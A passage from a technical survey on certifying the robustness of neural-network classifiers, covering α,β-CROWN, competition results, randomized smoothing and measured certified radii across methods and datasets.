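α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with optimised slopes. Fixing a hidden unit's state cuts the input ball along an awkward surface, but bound propagation works best on the whole ball. The β part of the method gets around this with a multiplier. Where a unit's input z is non-negative, the score is at least the score minus βz, for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on this difference over the whole ball is therefore valid for the part of the ball where the unit is on. The program chooses β to make the bound as large as possible, and it can process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

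According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN also adds constraints on several units at once, which reduces the error from treating the units separately. For networks with few inputs, many tools split the input ranges instead of the hidden units.

### Why exactness is expensive

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ball contains a perturbation that changes a ReLU network's decision is NP-complete. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates why by translating 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, into a network with one hidden layer. Each input represents a variable and ranges from 0 to 1. Some hidden units evaluate the formula, and the others make a second output positive if any input is not exactly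 0 or 1. The first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero or below only if the formula has a solution. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v hidden units, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Approximating the true distance is hard too. Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified l_1 radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true distance for every ReLU network with n units. The o(1) term vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem is asymptotic and gives no exact factor for a network of this size. The proof encodes set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

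These results describe the worst case for each network size, and many practical problems are far easier. In 2017 Katz's exact solver, Reluplex, could take hours to solve a single problem about a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks of the same size, which produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. Three tools solved all 186 of its problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

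### Networks trained for loose bounds

The same function can be easy or hard to certify depending on its weights. Interval bounds gave the variant h a radius of only 1, but one can also write it as

h(x) = x₂ + 2 + ReLU(x₁ − 2) + ReLU(2 − x₁)

In this version, the terms no longer conflict. The interval lower limit is 3 − r when r is at least 1, so interval bounds certify the true distance, 3.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training favours weights of this kind. For each training image, it computes interval bounds at a chosen radius and minimises the loss for the worst scores those bounds allow. Conflicting terms increase this loss even if the function is robust, so training reduces them along with the real weaknesses. Simple bounds can then certify the trained network well. The restriction also makes it harder to fit the data, so many recent methods mix the interval loss with an ordinary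 loss on attacked images.

Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with one such mixture, MTL-IBP. They come from running α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| l_∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7-layer | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | 7-layer, wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
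| 8/255 | 7-layer | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | 7-layer, wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for the larger radius left far fewer images undecided, probably because satisfying interval bounds over a larger ball constrains the weights more. They were also much less accurate. At 2/255, the wider network has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one but could be more robust, because the certificate requires too much computation to decide every image. If every undecided image were safe, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower network.

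Tighter verification does not always make up for a less suitable architecture. SortNet, the l_∞ network from the previous section, certified more images at 8/255 than either network in the table, using one forward pass per image, but it certified fewer than both at 2/255.

### New layers need new bounds

Fast-Lin and CROWN handled only fully connected layers. A program can rewrite a convolution as a fully connected layer, but the resulting matrix is huge and mostly zeros. Boopathy and colleagues therefore derived new formulas, called CNN-Cert, in which the bounds are convolutions.

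For m layers with n filters of size k × k and images of size r × r, this reduces the computational complexity from O(r⁶m²n³) to O(r²m⁶k⁴n³). The new complexity grows much faster with depth because each unit depends on a patch of the image that widens with every layer. The old complexity divided by the new is (r/mk)⁴, so the advantage disappears once mk, roughly the width of that patch, reaches the width of the image. In the reported experiments, CNN-Cert was up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin, and the advantage was usually smaller for larger networks.

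Other layers needed their own formulas. Batch normalisation is easy, because after training it only scales and shifts its inputs. Residual blocks add a layer's input to its output, so the bounds need an extra linear term. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, requires a new pair of linear bounds, and these can be quite loose. For LeNet, a small image network, the average certified l_∞ radius on MNIST was 0.012 with pooling and 0.027 without. Yet attacks needed larger perturbations to succeed on the version with pooling, 0.171 on average against 0.124. The two versions have different weights, but the comparison suggests that the certified radius is smaller with pooling because the bounds are looser, not because the network is less robust.

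General tools now automate much of this work. The library behind α,β-CROWN, auto_LiRPA, breaks a network into a graph of basic operations and combines a bounding rule for each one. Ladner and colleagues list convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers among the supported architectures, and sigmoid and trigonometric functions among the operations. A new operation still needs a new rule, and the bounds for a supported operation may not be tight. For example, the transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images in the competition's benchmark have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they use batch normalisation in place of the usual layer normalisation. The tangent-plane formula needs no new rule when the layers change, as long as the output function remains convex.

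### Verifiers in competition

The 2026 competition had eleven teams, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, and the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of the 2,400 possible points. It answered 3,164 questions, proving the stated property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

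SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry without branch and bound, shows how much that technique contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if all three are inconclusive. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the gap in proofs comes from weaker hardware and from benchmarks it couldn't handle. On the aircraft networks, which it could handle, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

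The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly by combining known techniques. Building tools that produce architecture-specific certificates may therefore now take much less work.

Verifiers still fail to answer some questions. One benchmark has 60 questions about networks trained with MTL-IBP, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

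A competition can't easily show whether a tool's proofs are correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* therefore constructs problems whose answers follow from the way the networks were built. It gave five verifiers 225 robust instances, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Verifier | Certified | Wrongly declared unsafe | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
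|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The tests ran on CPUs, which puts tools designed for GPUs at a disadvantage. For the 22 networks with polynomial activations, the evidence of robustness is that a numerical search found no boundary point inside the ball. This is weaker than a proof because the search can miss such a point.

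The results depended heavily on the type of problem. PyRAT certified all 14 networks in a family whose units switch on and off in linked pairs, while NeuralSAT certified six and Marabou two. NeuralSAT did best when the radius was close to the exact distance, certifying 27 of 31 instances, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each certified 19. In another family, the predicted class has a constant score and the other classes have convex scores. A proof therefore needs upper bounds on convex functions, as it does for the non-sensitive class of a feature-convex classifier. Three of the tools certified 19 of the 22 instances in this family, which have 100 inputs each.

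Many of the false alarms came from numerical tolerances, for example when the radius was 99.9% of the exact distance. A separate test on networks known to be unsafe found a more dangerous error in one popular verifier. The verifier checked each way the property could fail but, under certain settings, reported only the last result, so it could certify a network as safe after finding a valid attack. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

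## Randomized smoothing as an architecture-independent alternative

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box that takes an input and returns a class, so unlike bound propagation, it does not need a rule for each kind of layer. The certificate covers a different classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class.

### The vote and its radius

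The base classifier f is the network itself. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x and returns the class that f is most likely to choose under this noise. A class's vote share is the probability that f chooses it under this noise.

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first robustness guarantee for such classifiers, but their radius was smaller than it had to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest possible one. If the top class has vote share p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation with an l_2 norm below R changes g's decision, where

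R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof asks how far a perturbation δ could reduce the vote share if f were as unfavourable as possible.

1. Moving the input from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. At any point y, the new probability density divided by the old one is exp(δ·(y − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/2σ²), which grows as y moves in the direction of δ.
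2. The worst f returns the top class only where this ratio is smallest, since those points lose the most probability. The ratio depends only on how far y lies along δ, so these points form a half-space, and the worst f is a linear classifier.
3. For this f, the vote share at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 can reduce the vote share from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst, and one of size 0.64 can reduce it to 0.5.

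Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the worst f is a classifier that could exist. If f is linear, g makes the same decisions as f, and the radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For example, the point (2, 1) is 1.4 from the boundary of the linear classifier 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4. With σ = 0.5, the vote share there is 0.9974, and the formula gives a radius of 1.4.

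Cohen and colleagues also mention a later result that connects smoothing to Lipschitz certificates. For any base classifier f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has an l_2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing this score by that bound gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. The bound depends only on the noise level σ, so calculating it doesn't require the network's weights.

With many classes, the top class may have less than half of the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula using the vote shares of the top two classes can still certify such inputs. For shares of 0.45 and 0.2, with σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.18.

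### The price of sampling

For a neural network, one can only estimate the vote shares. Cohen and colleagues first run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then on 100,000 new copies to count its votes. From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, and they use one minus that bound for p_B. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains. They allow a failure probability of 0.001 per input, so on average up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false.

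Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p_A equals 1. After n unanimous votes with failure probability α, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the certified radius is at most

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With n = 100,000 noise samples and a failure probability of α = 0.001, randomized smoothing can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when the noise level σ is 0.5. Certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, all classified the same way, and 5σ would take about 24 million.

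On a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 hours. Predicting a class without a radius needs far fewer votes than certification does. With 100 votes, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions inside the certified radius by moving the input to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

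The method's great advantage was that it worked on large networks. Cohen and colleagues certified a 50-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other kind of certificate could do at the time:

| l_2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so ordinary accuracy falls. The 37% at radius 1 is still well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached in 2026, but LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take one forward pass.

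### Which classifier the certificate covers

Smoothing does better than the tangent-plane certificate in three of the four senses of architecture independence. Its formula contains no layers, its computation needs only class labels and not scores or gradients, and its theorem holds for every base classifier, so nobody has to prove that f is convex or Lipschitz.

The bump argument shows that no positive radius is sound for all functions. Smoothing avoids this problem by certifying g instead of f and accepting a small chance of error. In the earlier example, subtracting a narrow bump from the linear classifier moved the nearest boundary point to within 0.01 of the input (2, 1). With σ = 0.5, only about three noisy copies in a million land where the bump changes the decision, so the vote share barely changes and the certified radius remains 1.40. This radius is sound for g, but it is more than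 100 times the distance from the input to the boundary of f.

The owner of a network therefore has to deploy the vote itself to benefit from the certificate. Every prediction then requires many runs of the network, and some predictions will differ from those of the original network.

### Training on noise, denoisers and adapters

The fourth sense, that training stays the same, holds in theory but rarely in practice. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, over forty times the radius of 0.64 in the example. A network trained only on clean photographs usually can't recognise images with this much noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that adding noise in training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 0.8% to 41.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.2% to 45.4% on ImageNet.

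One can instead add a denoiser that tries to restore each noisy copy before the network classifies it. The denoiser and the network together form a base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged, and the network can remain a black box. Many recent denoisers are diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise step by step.

Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, instead add a small module, the adapter, to the network. They freeze the network's feature extractor and train the adapter on noisy images. A linear layer then classifies the sum of the adapter's output and the extracted features. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, they report a certified accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary noise training and 45.8% for a method with a diffusion denoiser. However, the frozen network in this experiment had already been trained on noise, and the figures for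 the other methods come from earlier papers. An adapter also requires access to the network's features, which someone who can only query the network doesn't have.

### Other norms

An l_2 radius also holds under l_1, but other noise can certify a larger l_1 radius. Suppose the noise is uniform over a cube of width w. Moving the input by δ shifts the cube, and at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/w of the shifted cube lies outside the original. The vote share p_A can't fall by more than this fraction, so with two classes the l_1 radius is w(p_A − ½). For a width of 4 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 1.6.

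In Lin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, smoothing with uniform noise certified 59.4% of images at an l_1 radius of 1, while two earlier methods with Laplace noise certified 33.2% and 38.8%. All three methods used networks trained on noisy images.

*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) automatically computes a radius for any continuous noise distribution and any l_p norm. For a given direction, it uses the likelihood ratio to find how far the input can move before the worst-case vote is tied. It then searches for the direction in which this distance is smallest, taking less than ten seconds per image. The radii closely matched those given by known formulas. But if the search misses the worst direction, the radius is too large, so these radii are approximations, not strict certificates.

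No choice of noise works well for l_∞ in high dimensions. If an attacker shifts each of d coordinates by r, a base classifier could detect the shift by averaging the coordinates, which reduces independent noise by a factor of √d but leaves the shift intact. The noise in each coordinate must therefore be of order r√d to hide the shift. For an l_∞ radius of 8/255, r√d is about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

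*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs by three groups that certificates based on vote shares cannot avoid this kind of limit. If the classifier is to remain accurate, the certified l_p radius for large p is at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for l_∞. Higher resolution partly compensates, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing, so an image with more pixels stays recognisable under more noise. If the tolerable σ grows as fast as √d, the l_∞ radius stays constant.

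### Smoothing without random error

For l_1, one can replace the random sample with a short, complete list of cases. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, explain a method they first published in 2021. It divides each pixel's range into bins of width Λ, starting from a random offset, and gives the base classifier only the limits of the bin that contains the pixel's value. The smoothed score is the base classifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1, averaged over all offsets.

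If a pixel changes by δ_i, the chance that a bin edge separates the old value from the new one is at most δ_i/Λ. The chance that this happens to at least one pixel is therefore at most ‖δ‖₁/Λ. If it happens to none, the base classifier receives the same information as before, so the average score has an l_1 Lipschitz constant of 1/Λ. The certified radius is Λ/2 times the gap between the two highest average scores.

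Digital images have 256 brightness levels, so only 255Λ different offsets matter for each pixel. The proof doesn't require the offsets of different pixels to be independent, so Levine and Feizi link them in a fixed pattern in which one offset determines all the others. For Λ = 2, the exact average then takes 510 runs of the network. Average scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a radius of 0.8 with no probability of failure. However, the base classifier has to learn from bin limits instead of ordinary pixels.

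Levine and Feizi's newer work extends this to p between 0 and 1, where the size of a perturbation depends on the sum of |δ_i|^p. Changing one pixel by 0.64 and changing 64 pixels by 0.01 each are equally large perturbations under l_1, but for p = ½ their sums are 0.8 and 6.4. Levine and Feizi also draw the bin width at random, choosing its distribution so that the chance of separating two values that differ by δ_i is proportional to |δ_i|^p. The same argument then gives a deterministic certificate.

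### Using the gradient of the vote share

Cohen's radius is the best possible from the vote shares alone, but the same noisy runs contain more information. Under Gaussian noise, the top class's vote share is a smooth function of the input even if f jumps between classes. Its gradient is the average, over all noisy copies, of a vector that equals the noise divided by σ² when f returns the top class and zero otherwise. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate this gradient from the labels alone, without backpropagation.

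Measuring the gradient of the vote share can increase the certified radius because the worst-case classifier, which is linear, has the steepest gradient possible for a given vote share. For σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, that gradient has length 0.35, and a shorter measured gradient rules the linear classifier out. If the measured gradient is zero, for example, the worst remaining f returns the top class in a slab centred on x, and the l_2 radius rises from 0.64 to 0.82. Using the gradient never reduces the radius, and leaves it unchanged only if f is linear.

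In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gains were large for l_1 perturbations and for attacks on a single colour channel, but small for ordinary l_2 perturbations. Estimating the gradient is also hard in high dimensions, because random errors in thousands of coordinates add up. To estimate the gradient's length, Mohapatra and colleagues multiply the averages from two separate batches, because their errors are independent and tend to cancel.

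In principle, one could also use second and higher derivatives. A Gaussian-smoothed vote share equals its power series around x everywhere, so all its derivatives at x together determine it. They would give the exact region in which the top class keeps a majority, and the dimension limits for vote shares would no longer apply. But this needs infinitely many derivatives, each estimated from samples.

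### Cheaper sampling

Many inputs don't need 100,000 votes. With σ = 0.5 and an observed vote share of 0.9, 100,000 votes certify a radius of 0.63, and 1,000 votes certify about 0.56. Using fewer votes reduces the radius more when the votes are nearly unanimous, because 1,000 votes can certify at most about 2.5σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for this reduction and applies it to models that process both images and text.

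A program can also stop sampling as soon as it has enough votes to decide whether an input is safe at a given radius. Ordinary confidence bounds don't allow this, because checking them repeatedly raises the chance of an error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voracek, 2024) uses confidence sequences, which remain valid at every sample size. At radius 0.5, the decision took 531 samples on average, against 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At radius 2, it took 2,130 against 4,623. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this approach reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.4% to 40.9%.

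*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling for new inputs by training a second network to predict the top vote share from the clean image in one pass. The method measures how much this network tends to overestimate on a separate set of images, then subtracts a fixed offset from every later prediction. On four data sets, the share of images that were correctly classified and certified at any positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from 10,000 samples. Preparing the training data took so many runs that the method saved computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

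However, the main comparison allowed a failure probability of 25%, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 0.1%. At 1%, the offset for CIFAR-10 rises from 0.02 to 0.40, so the corrected vote share can't exceed 0.60. This limits the radius to 0.06 at the σ of 0.25 used there. For CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the offset is 0.76, so the corrected vote share can't reach the necessary majority for any image. The guarantee is also an average over inputs that resemble the calibration images, and an attacker can choose other inputs.

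Lin and colleagues replace the runs on noisy inputs with a calculation. They approximate the feature extractor near x by a linear function, calculate how the noise would spread the scores, and draw samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. This reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 691 to 1.4 seconds for a small network on a Raspberry Pi. The method needs the last layer's weights and the extractor's derivatives, so it can't treat the network as a black box.

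They report a certified accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, without noise in training. But their confidence bound applies to the fitted distribution, which can be very different from the network's actual votes. At their σ of 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of at least 84%. When they counted real votes for a network trained without noise, the correct class had a certified majority on only 8.4% of images. Most of the new radii therefore can't be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier.

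## Measured radii and running times

Pfrommer and colleagues compared the tangent-plane certificate with seven other methods on four two-class tasks. They trained a separate network for each method on each task, then measured the radius each method could certify for the sensitive class and how long certification took.

### Tasks, networks and thresholds

The four tasks are:

- MNIST: telling handwritten threes, the sensitive class, from eights.
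- Malimg: telling one large malware family of 2,949 files from an equally large random sample of the other 24 families. The mixed sample is the sensitive class. Each file is an image of 512 by 512 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of clothing: telling shirts from T-shirts, its hardest pair of classes.
- CIFAR-10: telling cats, the sensitive class, from dogs.

The experiments used the first 1,000 test images of each task. If about half of these belong to the sensitive class, a certified accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about two percentage points.

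| Certificate | Network |
|---|---|
| Tangent plane | MNIST and Malimg: convex, hidden layers of 200 and 50 units. Fashion-MNIST: convex, 3 convolutional layers. CIFAR-10: convex, 5 convolutional layers |
| Smoothing with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise | ResNet-18; for CIFAR-10, a 40-layer Wide ResNet |
| Splitting, the deterministic l_1 smoothing of Levine and Feizi | The same as for the other smoothing methods |
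| α,β-CROWN | One hidden layer of 200 units |
| Cayley, a design with orthogonal layers for l_2 | MNIST: hidden layers of 200 and 50 units. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10: ResNet-9 |
| l_∞-distance network | 5 layers with 5,120 units per hidden layer; for CIFAR-10, 6 layers |

The smoothing methods used deep networks, while α,β-CROWN used a very small one because its running time can grow exponentially with network size. Pfrommer and colleagues trained the α,β-CROWN network only on l_∞ attacks, although they also measured its l_1 and l_2 radii. They trained the CIFAR-10 smoothing networks for 1,200 passes through the data and the other CIFAR-10 networks for 150.

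To balance the accuracy of the two classes, they moved each classifier's decision threshold. This is simple when the classifier outputs scores. With smoothing, the base network's threshold affects the vote only indirectly, so they used a binary search that reran the vote on the test set until the two accuracies differed by less than 1%. The resulting accuracies were:

| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
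|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent plane | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 99.8% | 98.0% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Laplace smoothing | 99.8% | 98.0% | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Uniform smoothing | 99.6% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 67.2% |
| Splitting | 98.4% | 98.6% | 85.8% | 73.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2% | 97.7% | 83.9% | 61.6% |
| Cayley | 100% | – | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| l_∞-distance network | 100% | – | 79.4% | – |

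Cayley and the l_∞-distance network were too slow for Malimg. The l_∞-distance network stayed near 50% accuracy throughout training on cats and dogs, although it could learn easier pairs such as planes and cars.

Balancing makes the two classes equally accurate within each method, but accuracy still differs between methods. This hardly matters on MNIST and Malimg. On CIFAR-10, Cayley was 8 points more accurate than the feature-convex network and α,β-CROWN was 6 points less accurate, so differences in radius there may partly reflect how much accuracy each network gave up.

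### Running times

All experiments ran on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The table shows seconds per input:

| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent plane | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| α,β-CROWN, one radius | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
| Cayley | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |
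| l_∞-distance network | 0.14 | – | 0.12 | – |

Smoothing with Laplace or uniform noise took about as long as smoothing with Gaussian noise. The tangent-plane certificate was about 1,300 to 38,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing. It was also 2,000 to 5,000 times faster than α,β-CROWN, which needs a separate run for every radius.

These ratios depend partly on the networks, but counting passes through a network removes that effect. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the tangent-plane certificate takes roughly as long as three forward passes. For smoothing, Pfrommer and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which is about 3,300 times as much work as the tangent-plane certificate on the same network.

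On MNIST, the Cayley network had the same layer sizes as the feature-convex one and was about three times faster, as expected of a certificate that needs only a forward pass. On CIFAR-10 it was 25 times slower, because it used a much larger network with layers that need more computation. The tangent-plane certificate's speed advantage over Cayley there therefore comes from the difference in networks, not from the certificate formula.

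The comparison of radii also somewhat favours smoothing. To save time, Pfrommer and colleagues multiplied the vote counts by ten and computed the radii as if they had used 100,000 copies. For a unanimous vote, this raises the Gaussian radius from 3.2σ to 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothing radii are therefore projections of what more sampling would probably give, and actually using 100,000 copies would have taken about ten times longer.

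### Certified radii in the three norms

Pfrommer and colleagues plot certified accuracy against the radius rather than tabulating the values, so their results are best reported as rankings.

Under l_1, the feature-convex networks had radii similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks. Only α,β-CROWN came close. The advantage was greatest on Malimg, where their radii were about a hundred times those of the smoothing methods.

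Under the l_2 norm, the feature-convex radii were generally slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing. The noise level limits the radius that smoothing can certify, to about 2.9 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (noise level 0.75) and about 5.7 on CIFAR-10 (noise level 1.5).

Under l_∞, the l_∞-distance networks had clearly larger certified radii than the other methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although their accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was the lowest of all the methods. The feature-convex radii were comparable to those of smoothing and α,β-CROWN on all four tasks.

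The pattern probably comes from the dual norms in the tangent-plane formula. The l_1 radius depends on the largest single entry of the gradient, and a classifier with more input pixels tends to rely less on each one. The l_∞ radius depends on the sum of the entries' absolute values, which tends to grow with the number of pixels. If the gradient of a Malimg classifier were spread evenly over all 262,144 pixels, the l_1 radius would be 512 times the l_2 radius, and the l_∞ radius would be 1/512 of it.

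Converting radii between norms also affects the l_1 ranking. Cayley and the l_∞-distance network certify other norms, so their converted l_1 radii may be far below the true l_1 distance. The fairest l_1 comparison is therefore among the methods that compute l_1 radii directly: Laplace and uniform smoothing, splitting and α,β-CROWN.

The coordinate-wise formula derived earlier would give l_1 radii up to twice as large on CIFAR-10, using the same two passes and no retraining.

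### Reading the malware result

Each Malimg pixel is one byte of a file, scaled to between 0 and 1. Changing one byte therefore adds at most 1 to the l_1 distance, so an l_1 radius of 1,000 covers any change to fewer than 1,000 bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that this guarantee has little immediate practical value, since a malware author can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes but not what the program does.

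The hundredfold advantage looks larger than it might otherwise, partly because of the noise levels used in the comparison. Pfrommer and colleagues tried four levels for the standard smoothing methods on Malimg and used the highest, σ = 14. Gaussian smoothing still classified 98.0% of the files correctly at that level, so it could probably have tolerated more noise and certified larger radii. For splitting, they went up to 100 and stopped because of the running time, not because accuracy had collapsed.

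The comparison also depends on the choice of norm. At σ = 14, Gaussian smoothing can certify an l_2 radius of at most about 53, which is also a valid l_1 radius. But changing k bytes moves a file by at most √k in l_2 distance, so an l_2 radius of 53 covers changes to about 2,800 bytes, more than fifty times as many as an l_1 radius of 53 guarantees. Only files with nearly unanimous votes would reach this limit, but if an attacker can edit only a limited number of bytes, the two methods may be much closer than they appear on the l_1 curves.

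### Radii that come from the network

The certified radius is the product of two numbers:

certified radius = tightness × true distance

where tightness is the certified radius divided by the true distance. Suppose that one network has a certified radius of 6 and another has 3. If the true distances are 8 and 3, the second certificate is tighter (100% against 75%), and the first network is simply more robust. If the true distances are 8 and 12, the second network is more robust, but its certificate finds only a quarter of the distance. Someone who sees only the radii 6 and 3 can't tell these cases apart.

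The paper's experiments show how well each combination of network, training and certificate performs, which is what someone choosing a complete system needs to know. They don't show how tight the tangent-plane certificate is, because none of them runs α,β-CROWN, or any other method that uses the layers, on the feature-convex networks.

Training alone can change the radii a lot. Pfrommer and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with different strengths of the penalty on its gradient, keeping the architecture and the certificate the same. Without the penalty, the accuracy was 72.6%. With the strength used in the main comparison, it was 68.0%, and with the highest strength, 65.8%. The certified radii grew as accuracy fell. (Scaling down the whole score would also shrink its gradient, but would leave the radius unchanged, so the penalty helps only because the ordinary training loss keeps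 the scores from shrinking too.)

Replacing the feature map with the identity generally gave larger radii but reduced accuracy from 72.6% to 60.2% when cats were the sensitive class, and from 72.4% to 66.4% when dogs were. The difference between these drops shows that the loss of accuracy depends on which class has to fit inside a convex set.

Certified radii also depend on the data. Pfrommer and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of MNIST digits and compared the median radii. Pairs that included a 0 or a 1 were typically easy to certify, while 3 and 8, the pair in the main comparison, were among the hardest. Swapping the sensitive class usually made little difference, but it mattered for 1 and 9 and for 4 and 8.

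α,β-CROWN had a limit of 30 seconds per query and took 6.1 seconds on average on MNIST and 9.1 on CIFAR-10, so at most about 20% and 30% of the queries, respectively, can have reached the limit. When branch and bound finishes, it gives an exact answer for that network and radius. Most of the α,β-CROWN results were therefore probably exact, and a better certificate could have improved only those where the program ran out of time. At radii where the feature-convex network's certified accuracy exceeds the α,β-CROWN result by more than the share of undecided images, the feature-convex network must truly be more robust, since its certified accuracy can't exceed its true robustness.

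Anderson and colleagues compared the min-max classifier only with an ordinary ReLU network certified by α,β-CROWN, not with a feature-convex network. They report nearly equal accuracies, 97.8% for the min-max classifier and 98.0% for the ReLU network. The ReLU network's hidden layer had 100 units, the fewest that matched the min-max classifier's accuracy. However, they trained the ReLU network on attacks of up to 0.3 in l_∞ distance and the min-max classifier on attacks of up to 0.05.

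The min-max certificate is exact under mild conditions, so its radii are true distances. If α,β-CROWN also finished its searches, both curves show true robustness. In that case, the min-max classifier's larger radii come entirely from the classifier, and the certificates differ only in running time.

### A test that separates the two causes

The MNIST network is a good candidate for a direct test, because its feature map is the identity and it has only 250 hidden units. For each correctly classified three, one could compute:

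1. the tangent-plane radius,
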